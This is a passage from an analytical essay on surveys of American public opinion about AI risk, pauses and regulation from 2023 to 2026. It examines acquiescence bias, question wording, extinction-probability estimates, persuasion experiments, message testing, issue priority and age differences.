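Pauketat and colleagues left out "no opinion" answers when they calculated agreement, so 71% and 37% are shares of the people who had a view on each statement. If the same people had a view on both, at least 8% of them agreed with both. But if 10% of the sample had no opinion on the statement of support and an entirely different 10% had none on the statement of opposition, agreement would be 63.9% and 33.3% of the whole sample. Those shares add up to less than 100%, so it is possible that nobody agreed with both. People with no opinion on one statement probably had none on the other, so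 8% is a reasonable minimum but not a strict one. The 49% who called AI development too fast is a share of everyone surveyed, so the gap between that figure and the 71% is smaller than 22 points if many people had no opinion on regulation.

Some people may have agreed with both statements because they read quickly and missed the one word that differs, rather than out of acquiescence. The survey's attention check would not have caught people who agree with everything, because it told respondents to choose "Agree". Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have published the raw data for the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, so anyone could count how many people actually agreed with both statements and check whether the same people agreed with everything else.

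Support for the regulation falls below 71% after allowing for people who agree with any statement, but it remains a majority. If 8% agreed with anything and everyone else answered consistently, then 68% of the rest (63 of 92) supported the regulation. The share who disagreed with the statement of opposition gives a lower figure of 63%. For slowing AI, the last column of the table shows that in the worst case only 34% gave consistent answers in favour, and the rest of the apparent majority would have been just as willing to agree with the opposite.

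Questions that offer a choice between two positions help with acquiescence, since there is no single statement to agree with. In an Ipsos poll of April 2023 listed by AI Impacts, 75% said that the "unchecked development of AI" was the bigger risk, and 21% said that government regulation slowing down AI was. Acquiescence can't explain a margin that wide, but the word "unchecked" probably contributed to it, because it makes almost anything sound bad.

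### Arguments before the question

The AI Policy Institute put brief arguments before many of the questions in its July 2023 poll. This can be reasonable, because most respondents had never thought about whether the government should license AI developers, and a short explanation may produce a more considered answer than a bare question. But it also lets the sponsor choose what respondents have in mind when they answer, and they know only what the sponsor has just told them.

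The institute's strongest result for caution, the 82% to 8% preference for going "slowly and deliberately", came from one of these questions. The question on which 72% wanted to slow AI down was asked without arguments. The arguments may not explain all of the ten-point difference, because the answer options also differed. Someone content with the present pace can choose to go slowly and deliberately, which sounds like ordinary prudence, but may hesitate to say that AI should slow down.

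The rest of the poll doesn't show how much the arguments added to support, because the proposals presented with and without them are too different to compare. Among the specific policies that followed an argument, support ranged from 56% for regulating the supply of specialised chips to 76% for requiring AI-generated images to carry proof of their origin. Without an argument, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI. Giving half the sample the arguments and the other half only the question would have measured the effect at almost no extra cost.

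A Data for Progress poll suggests that responses depend on whether a question properly presents the opposing case. In March 2023, according to AI Impacts, the pollster showed likely voters one message in favour of slowing AI and one against. 56% sided with the first and 35% with the second, a clear lead but much narrower than the institute's 82% to 8%. The two polls aren't directly comparable, because Data for Progress polled likely voters and did so four months earlier. They still suggest that a campaign should expect more opposition than the institute's result implies once the other side begins to argue back.

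### Estimates of the chance of extinction

Answers to questions about a pause varied less than answers to questions about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. In March 2023, Public First asked about the risk that an advanced AI would cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 15%.

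Neither the periods the two polls asked about nor the events between them easily explain the difference. Public First asked about a period more than twenty years longer, which should have raised its figure. The letter, the CAIS statement and months of news coverage came between the polls, but it is hard to believe that they multiplied the public's estimate by fifteen when, on Rethink's measure, daily worry about AI barely changed between April and June.

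The response options are a better explanation. Public First offered six, and AI Impacts notes that 1% was the third lowest, so an unsure respondent who picked something near the middle of the list would have landed on or next to 1%. Rethink asked for an actual percentage from 0 to 100, where the middle is 50%, and unsure people often pick a round number. Respondents use the options as a hint about what a sensible answer is, and they rely on that hint most when they have never thought about the question before.

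The average is even more easily distorted than the median. In Rethink's June poll it was 26%, although the most common answer was around 1%. Suppose a third of respondents picked numbers at random between 0 and 100 and everyone else answered 5%. The average would be about 20%, four times the answer most people gave. Rethink warned against summarising its results with a single number and thought that the answers could depend heavily on the options available. It also cautioned that people who give a probability may not fully understand what it implies.

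Answers also depend on whether a poll uses words or numbers. From its April poll, which used verbal options, Rethink estimated that 66% of adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, it estimated that only 13% would put the chance at exactly zero. The June question covered a longer period, which may explain part of the difference. But many people who say "not at all likely" probably mean that the chance is small, and would write 1% or 2% if asked for a number.

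Changing only the period also has a large effect. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. The higher figure for fifty years makes sense, since a longer period leaves more time for things to go wrong. In a YouGov poll the same month that set no time limit, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. All three questions are defensible, so a percentage in a headline means very little without the period and the verbal scale.

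Naming a threat also raises concern about it. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. At least 23% must therefore have expressed concern about nuclear weapons ending humanity after saying they weren't concerned about humanity ending. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. A quarter of respondents were also at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. Almost any threat a pollster lists seems to draw some concern, which matters when interpreting the 46% who were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity.

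People may also hide what they really think, perhaps because they don't want to appear unhinged. To test this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people are more honest about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, both higher than the 9% who held the view themselves. Respondents may have slightly understated their own fears or overestimated everyone else's, and Rethink could not tell which.

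These questions are still useful for tracking change, if a pollster repeats one in the same form, and for comparing groups within one poll. But they don't show that the public believes there is a 15% chance of extinction, because a different list of options would probably have produced a different figure.

### Whether news and talks changed minds

If people's estimates are this unsettled, a campaign might easily change them. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of extinction risks, was among the first to test this with real news coverage. It asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and counted them as aware if they mentioned AI, robots or computers unprompted.

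For its first set of media tests, the observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch participants through Prolific and divided them between ten surveys of 50. Participants answered questions, read an article or watched a video about the dangers of AI, and then answered the same questions again. Afterwards, an average of 40% mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

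The study had no control group, so it can't show how many people would have changed their lists anyway when asked a second time. People who have just watched a news report about AI destroying humanity will have AI on their minds when asked what might destroy humanity, whether or not the report convinced them. With 50 people per survey, the margin of error on a figure of 40% is about 14 points in either direction, so much of the apparent difference between news items may be noise. The study does show that people understood the message and that a fair number were willing to repeat it minutes later.

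In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran a follow-up with 350 Americans, again in groups of 50. It also asked about a six-month pause on training models more capable than GPT-4 and about people's inclination to vote, both before and after they saw the material. Answers to these questions are more useful to a campaign than estimates of how likely the world is to end. However, the design had the same weakness, and people can say they would vote for something without having to do it.

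Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran far larger tests with proper control groups. They wanted to know whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Critics of the pause letter and the CAIS statement often argued that such warnings do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three experiments from February to June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain.

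Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. These changes are small, but they came from five headlines, far fewer than a person might see in a normal week.

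The results for immediate harms are more mixed than the paper's title implies. The table shows the effect of extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for multiple tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| How people rated immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
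|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they occurred | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
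| Their impact if they occurred | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If warnings about extinction were a distraction, the differences should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, is larger than any of the increases and narrowly missed statistical significance. It would deserve more attention if it had appeared again, but the sign reversed in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi seem right to conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

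Their experiments can't address every version of the objection. Critics also worried that talk of extinction would take up newspaper space and parliamentary time, which are limited in a way that an individual's concern is not. The result is still encouraging for a campaign trying to recruit members of the public, because warning about extinction probably won't make potential allies care less about bias or jobs. Whatever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and much more likely to do so.

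In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event, which consisted of a 13-minute talk, a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes and a short Q&A. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, moderated and raised counterarguments, for example that models trained on human writing might be better placed to understand human values.

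Around 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. In each survey, they estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which is only one step on a scale with seven broad ranges. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Strong agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 73% to 85%.

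Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject before the event, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised them and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, though they accept that two people are very weak evidence. The comparison is also weakened because the survey asked about previous knowledge only after the event, when someone who had just heard an hour of persuasive new arguments might well have decided that they had known little beforehand.

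The study had no control group, but little else could have changed people's minds about AI within an hour, so an outside cause is unlikely. However, the audience knew what the speaker hoped to achieve and answered the same questions twice in the same room, so some may have given the answers he wanted. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Half of those present did not complete both surveys, and people who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in the second. The speaker was also one of the two authors. Above all, these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them agreed with the CAIS statement before Soares spoke. They resemble the people a campaign might recruit first rather than the wider public it would need later.

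### Choosing between messages

A message that changes people's beliefs may still not lead them to act. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, therefore asked 1,063 Americans online in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

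The experiment tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message a little more than three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate them all highly.

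Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about children also varied least in how well they did, which suggests that their success came from the theme rather than from one unusually effective message. In the mental health theme, a single message about a chatbot that had been a good therapist until it made its user doubt reality pulled down the average. The other two messages were about neutral.

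As that example shows, three messages are not many to represent a theme, and existential risk may have done badly partly because these particular messages about it were weak. The method also measures only how messages compare with one another, so the message in last place might still persuade a good number of people if they saw it on its own. The ranking can help a campaign choose which message to put on a leaflet, but it can't show whether the leaflet would persuade people.

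Trippenbach and colleagues use findings from psychology to explain why messages about existential risk did poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The first explanation fits the other experiments poorly. If people reflexively rejected messages about death, headlines about extinction should have had no effect or backfired, but the views of Hoes and Gilardi's participants moved slightly towards the warning. The lack of a personal connection fits better, because a person can accept that AI might be dangerous to humanity and still find a message about their child's chatbot more compelling.

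Nuclear weapons are an awkward historical case for all three explanations. The film *The Day After* (1983), about a nuclear war, raised public concern about a danger that was also abstract and deadly. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people at the time had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nothing comparable existed for AI in 2023, when the most familiar pictures of a machine takeover came from films that people knew were fiction.

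People ranked jobs as the theme most likely to make them act. In the foundation's focus groups, however, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, so they did not see much to demand from anyone. Jobs would also have been a difficult theme for a campaign against frontier AI, because someone who signs a petition over jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation, and could be satisfied with either while the labs continued to train larger models.

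### Lasting change and action

All of these studies measured their effects in the same sitting in which participants received the message. The observatory did not test how long its effects lasted, although it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Hoes and Gilardi excluded earlier participants from their later experiments, so they could not follow anyone over time, and the Harvard survey ended the same evening. A shift of six or seven points in someone's estimate of the chance of extinction might equally have lasted a month or disappeared by the next morning.

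There is even less evidence on behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi included questions about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development among their 19 outcomes, but their article reports only the results on how people judged AI's risks and benefits. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to predict their own behaviour, and people tend to overestimate what they will do. None of the studies recorded whether anyone later wrote to a legislator, gave money or attended a protest.

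Testing this would take many more people than most of these studies had, since few people do such things. Suppose that 1% of people who receive no message write to their representative within a month, and that a message doubles this to 2%. A researcher would need about 2,300 people in each of two groups, and some way to check what they had done, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The observatory's groups had 50 people each, so even at the 2% rate a group would have produced one letter on average.

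## How much the issue mattered to people

A pollster can find majority support for a policy that hardly any respondents had considered before the interview. Most people answer the questions they are asked, and those without an opinion form one on the spot from the wording, their general outlook and what they have recently heard. Their answers may be sincere but may change within a week. Rethink Priorities acknowledged this problem in April 2023 when it called for more work to make sure that its questions drew out "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

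### Unstable answers and issue publics

The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for doubting survey answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers at the University of Michigan had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin. The questions covered familiar subjects, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, which politicians had argued about for decades. People's 1956 answers to that question predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that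 a small group held fixed views on the question and that the rest answered more or less at random.

Such a group could be as small as 30% of people. If a share s of people never change sides and everyone else picks a side by coin toss each time, the share taking the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2, which equals 13 in 20 when s is 30%.

Converse thought that most people had opinions on some subjects, but that different minorities cared about different ones. A farmer might have firm views on crop prices and none on foreign aid. These minorities are the issue publics, and they matter to a campaign far out of proportion to their numbers in a poll. Other political scientists have disputed how many people have no real opinion. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability in people's answers came from vague questions, which people with steady views could read differently on different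 days. People could also read the phrase "some kinds of AI development" in different ways.

By the same reasoning, a pause could win majority support even if few people had thought about it. Suppose that 20% of Americans had settled views on pausing AI, evenly divided, and that the other 80% made up an answer each time they were asked, with a 65% chance of saying yes because a pause sounds prudent. Support would be 10% + 52% = 62%, about what YouGov found in April. If the same people answered again later, 36% of them would switch sides, but the total would still be 62%. Many people could therefore have changed their answers between April and August 2023, even though overall support for a pause held steady. A pollster could have detected this only by questioning the same people twice, months apart, and none of the year's national polls on a pause reported such a comparison.

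Even the made-up answers in this example contain some information. If people who have never thought about a pause lean towards it by 65 to 35, a campaign for one starts with an advantage, but it lacks people who already care about the issue.

### Daily worry

Rethink came closest to measuring how often people thought about AI. In April 2023 it asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects AI could have on their lives or on society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. According to AI Impacts, 21% worried a fair amount, 7% a lot and 1% nearly all the time.

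Rethink acknowledged that it had not asked how much people worried about other issues, so there was nothing to compare the AI figure with. Many Americans who care about the national debt or nuclear weapons presumably go weeks without worrying about them. If 72% had also said they worried little or not at all about climate change, the figure for AI would look ordinary.

The 8% who worried a lot or nearly all the time would be about 21 million adults, far more than any protest movement needs. Some of them may have answered carelessly, and most were probably not thinking about frontier AI. Rethink found that worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. It suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction, and that people may dwell on job loss more because they feel they can do something about it.

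Daily worry barely rose after the CAIS statement. Rethink Priorities calculated a 52% chance that a randomly chosen person in June would be more worried than a randomly chosen person in April. If worry had not changed, the chance would have been 50%.

### Rankings against other issues

Some pollsters compared AI with other dangers or political issues. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports a poll that Public First conducted in March, just before the pause letter. In May, Fox News (2023) asked registered voters how concerned they were about 16 issues. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country.

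| Poll in 2023 | What people judged | Result for AI | Highest result | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | Worry about dangers in the next 50 years | 56% | Major war, 79% | 6th of 7 |
| YouGov, April | Concern about causes of extinction | 46% | Nuclear weapons and world war, 66% each | 5th of 9 |
| YouGov, April | Causes at least somewhat likely to end humanity | 44% | Nuclear weapons, 70% | 7th of 9 |
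| Rethink Priorities, April | The single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% | Nuclear war, 42% | Last of 5 named causes |
| Fox News, May | Extreme or strong concern about national issues | 56% | Inflation, 90% | 13th of 16 |
| Gallup | The country's most important problem | Under 1% | Economic problems combined, 29–38% | Not comparable |

AI ranked highest in YouGov's list, where it came behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). That list also included an act of God, a worldwide inability to have children and an alien invasion, so AI ranked as high as it did partly because some of the alternatives were weak. In Public First's poll, more people worried about AI than about an asteroid strike. But when respondents were asked which of the same dangers posed a real risk of a breakdown in civilisation within fifty years, AI came last with 28%.

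The Fox News list is the most relevant to politics because it consisted mainly of things voters argue about. AI, at 56%, came below crime (81%), the debt limit (75%) and the banking system (65%), and above white supremacy (54%), Islamic terrorism (50%) and the coronavirus (32%). Fox put these questions to half its sample, with a margin of error of four points, so the order of several closely ranked issues could be due to chance. The answer scale had nothing between "very" and "not very" concerned, so mildly concerned voters had to choose one or the other. This makes the 56% hard to compare with other pollsters' figures but should not have affected the ranking much.

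Climate change also scored 56%, despite having had a mass movement for years. Concern about it was much more concentrated, though. Among Democrats, 79% were extremely or very concerned, so other voters must have been far below the average. A movement can recruit from a committed part of the population even if the whole country ranks its issue twelfth or thirteenth.

Gallup's figure seems to be the strongest evidence that the issue mattered little to people. AI Impacts cites it for the claim that AI was the most important political issue for less than 1% of people in 2023. Gallup has no separate category for AI and counts such answers under the advancement of computers and technology, which also never exceeded 1% in the seven months to June 2024 (Gallup, 2024). People can name more than one problem, so AI would have counted even if they named it second or third.

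The question sets a very high bar, though, so a low score doesn't rule out a mass movement. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that in September 2026, 1% of Americans named abortion, 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change, and less than half a percent named guns. All of these issues have large organised movements, and abortion and guns have them on both sides. AI's low score does mean that a politician in 2023 could ignore it without angering many voters, which was not true of inflation.

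### How 46% could be concerned and 4% rank AI first

YouGov's 46% is so much higher than Rethink's 4% mostly because YouGov asked people to rate nine threats separately, while Rethink made them choose one. YouGov's nine percentages add up to 418%, so the average person was at least somewhat concerned about four of the threats. One in ten was concerned about all nine, which included aliens. Someone who fears both nuclear war and AI, but thinks nuclear war is likelier, counts towards both threats in YouGov's poll and only towards nuclear war in Rethink's.

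This doesn't explain the whole gap. Both polls included nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and AI, in slightly different words. YouGov's concern figures for the five add up to 254%. If people had made their single choices in proportion to these figures, AI would have received about 18% (46 of 254) and nuclear war about 26%. Rethink's actual estimates were much further apart, so concern about AI must have been weaker in some way that the 46% figure doesn't measure.

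Concern about extinction from AI was weak partly because much of it was mild, with 18% of people very concerned and 28% only somewhat concerned. The rest of the weakness probably came from people thinking other causes of extinction were more likely. Rethink asked which cause was most likely, not which was most worrying, and far more of YouGov's respondents thought nuclear weapons were likely to end humanity than thought AI was. People may reasonably be concerned about several dangers and still have a clear view of which is the greatest.

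Public First's results suggest that AI ranked low partly because people thought other dangers were more likely. Among those who put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 in 100, 53% thought something else was more likely to destroy civilisation, while only 9% doubted that advanced AI would arrive within a century. A campaign would have found these people easier to persuade than people who thought the whole idea absurd, but it would still have had to convince them that AI belonged alongside nuclear war as a threat. The CAIS statement made that comparison, and most people agreed with it when a pollster read it to them, though few seem to have made the comparison themselves.

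Even before ChatGPT, people seemed more worried about AI when a poll asked about it alone than when they compared it with other risks. In 2017, according to AI Impacts, 50% of Americans agreed with a Morning Consult statement that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. A year later, GovAI's respondents ranked it around last on a list of 15 global risks. People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably inflated the first result, and so did the lack of other threats to compare AI with.

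### The harms people had in mind

When pollsters asked open-ended questions about AI, people mostly expressed feelings. In May 2023 Fox News asked voters for their first reaction to artificial intelligence. According to AI Impacts, the most common answers were fear or danger (16%), general dislike (11%) and caution or distrust (8%). Fox News reports that only 4% mentioned a threat to jobs. In August YouGov asked which type of AI first came to mind, and robots were the most common answer (20%), ahead of text generators (13%) and chatbots (10%).

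Polls that gave people a list of risks found more specific worries. In YouGov's August poll, the biggest concern was deepfakes, realistic but false video and audio made with AI, which worried 85%. Of seven risks in the AI Policy Institute's July poll, people were most concerned about someone using AI to hack their personal data (81%). In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll the same month, respondents most often saw misinformation (79%) and fraud (75%) as real, out of five risks. In September, AI Impacts' summary of the year's results placed misinformation, automation and the loss of privacy among the leading worries, ahead of loss of control, autonomous weapons and bias.

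In Public First's poll, 44% of people chose unemployment as an important risk, more than chose any other. Military robots came second with 34%, and 30% chose an advanced AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation, the same share as chose misinformation. The poll asked about the risks of "advanced AI", which may have led people to think of future systems rather than the chatbots and fake videos they already knew. Loss of control was a fairly common worry, but it rarely ranked first, and people chose it most often when the question was about the future.

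This ordering made it harder to campaign against frontier AI. The pause letter's proposal would have left every existing deepfake tool in place and done little about hacking. Voters who wanted protection from these harms had good reason to support rules on how people use AI, but less reason to care about the next training run. A pause was a better match for concerns about unemployment, because more capable models can replace more workers, though people worried about jobs may still want other remedies.

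### Whether AI became a higher priority after 2023

Campaigners can reply that new issues usually start near the bottom of the list. ChatGPT was less than six months old when Rethink and YouGov conducted their April polls, while voters had had decades to form views on inflation and crime. Priorities can also change very quickly. In October 2007, 22% of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important, and by November 2008, during the financial crisis, 77% did. Issues can also fall down the list. The coronavirus dominated public life in 2020 but was last on Fox's list three years later.

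AI had still not risen on Gallup's question by 2026, though three years should have been enough if people only needed to become familiar with it. From March to September 2026, the share naming the advancement of technology was never above 1%, and in four of those seven months it was below half a percent. The share naming unemployment or jobs, which may include some people worried about automation, was between 1% and 3%. Concern about the economy surged in 2008 because a crisis cost people their jobs and homes, and by September 2026 nothing comparable had happened to most Americans because of AI.

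Concern about AI did rise when Fox News repeated its poll question, from 56% of voters in 2023 to 63% in December 2025 and 66% in 2026. Sampling error would not easily explain the increase, but it is modest for a period in which AI went from a novelty to a tool that hundreds of millions of people used every week.

Voters also wanted the government to act soon. In May 2026, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In April 2023, 35% had told Fox that it was "very" important for the government to regulate AI, and 41% had said "somewhat". The questions differ too much to measure the change, but voters seem more insistent in the later poll. These answers don't show that AI had overtaken other issues, since a voter can call any number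 of issues urgent.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were a better test, because voters had to weigh AI against the other matters Congress decides. In a mid-October AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Far more named the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

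Weeks earlier, about 1% had named technology in answer to Gallup's question. Both results can be right, because Gallup's respondents had to think of the issue themselves, while people in the AP-NORC poll could name many issues. They evidently did, since these five percentages alone add up to 337%. Perhaps a third of Americans therefore thought AI relevant to their vote, and a tiny share would have raised it unprompted. The issue public in Converse's sense is between the two, probably nearer the lower figure.

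By then, people also had quite different things in mind when they talked about AI. The table separates what they thought about it from how much it mattered to them.

| Subject in 2026 | Opinion | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 66% of voters concerned (Fox News) | 35% named it among the most important issues for their vote (AP-NORC) |
| Jobs | 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation, 21% that it helps (Fox News) | 27% of workers worried about their own job becoming obsolete (Gallup) |
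| Data centres | 72% opposed one in their community, 21% supported it (Quinnipiac) | 30% of voters called their construction extremely important to their vote (Gallup) |
| Superintelligence | 58% of voters opposed companies building it (Bryson Gillette) | Not measured in these polls |

People were much more pessimistic about jobs in the country as a whole than about their own. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) gives the figures on job creation. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC finding that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to protect workers as AI develops. Yet *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete. That was seven points more than in 2025 but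 only five more than the 22% Gallup (2023) found in August 2023. The 2023 figure came from 491 workers, so a five-point difference could be chance if the later sample was of similar size. Worry about one's own job had probably started to rise, but it was not yet common.

Data centres were the AI issue that most clearly mattered in elections, and Fortune describes them as prominent in major races. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy extremely important and 50% said the same of health care, compared with Gallup's 30% for data centres. The war with Iran was at 47%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also puts these three at the top. Still, 30% is striking for a subject that was absent from the main AI polls of 2023, even though some of those voters presumably wanted the data centres built.

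Many opponents of a local data centre would presumably be content if the company built it in another state. But training larger models requires such data centres, so enough local refusals could slow frontier AI whatever the voters' reasons. Campaigns against frontier AI had gained possible allies, although blocking local data centres was not the campaigns' own demand.

Superintelligence is the subject closest to the pause letter's concerns, but there is the least evidence on how much it mattered to people. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. It found that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, suggested on this basis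 that fears about AI could steer the elections. But in 2023 most people also disliked the idea, and few ranked it as a high priority. To show an effect on votes, the firm would have needed to find people who preferred a candidate because of the issue.

Democrats won control of Congress (The Economist/YouGov post-election questionnaire, 2026), but the result is weak evidence of public opinion on AI. In AP-NORC's polling, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but 64% disapproved of his performance overall, so most of the AI figure probably reflects general opinion of Trump. Voters angry about prices, health care or the war had enough reason to vote against the president's party without thinking about AI.

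## How concern was spread across groups and countries

A national percentage doesn't show who holds a view, which matters because a campaign has to recruit particular people. A cause might have 60% support in every part of society, or it might have the support of nearly all teachers or churchgoers while most other people ignore it. The most detailed breakdown of support for a pause comes from Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), an online poll of 2,203 American adults taken from 3 to 6 April, just after the pause letter. It reports every answer for dozens of groups.

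### The age puzzle

Polls in 2023 seem to contradict each other about age. In a Pew Research Center poll, older people were much more likely than younger people to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a YouGov poll, younger people were twice as likely as older people to be concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities found in April that support for a pause was highest among the oldest people.

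| Question in 2023 | Poll | Younger adults | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, August | 42% (under 30) | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April | 60% (under 30) | 30% |
| Concerned that the human race will end, from any cause | YouGov, April | 62% (under 30) | 29% |
| Concerned about AI posing "an existential threat to humans" | Morning Consult, April | 63% (18–34) | 64% |
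| Support a pause on developing advanced AI | Morning Consult, April | 49% (18–34) | 67% |

Sampling error can't explain the contradiction. YouGov interviewed 1,000 people, so its two age groups probably had about 200 each. Sampling error could produce a gap of about nine points between groups that small, but the gap was 30 points. YouGov's earlier poll of more than 20,000 adults also found a strong age effect.

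Pew asked people whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Among people under 30, 17% were more excited than concerned, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over. The question measured only the balance between the two feelings, so young people may have worried as much as older people but been more excited. A young person who worries a great deal about AI but also enjoys using it would probably choose "equally concerned and excited", and so would someone who feels little of either.

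The age gap in YouGov's poll seems to have had little to do with AI. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and the gap between young and old was 33 points, slightly larger than the gap for AI. Gaps of similar size appeared for climate change, asteroids and an alien invasion. There was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war, perhaps because older people had lived under that threat for decades. Younger people were also more likely to expect the end soon, with 30% considering it at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group.

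Young people's greater use of AI may explain part of the age gap in concern, but not all of it. In YouGov's poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If use were the only factor, nearly nine in ten people under 30 would have had to be frequent users for concern in that group to reach 60%. In Morning Consult's poll that same week, only 24% of people aged 18 to 34 used an AI application at least weekly. Concern among the oldest group was also lower than among people of all ages who never used AI, so something besides use must have reduced it.

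One possible explanation is doubt about the technology. Rethink found that older people were considerably more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans, and that belief in any chance of extinction from AI declined with age. Someone who doubts that AI will become that intelligent has little reason to fear extinction from it, but can still dislike having it in daily life and see no harm in a pause.

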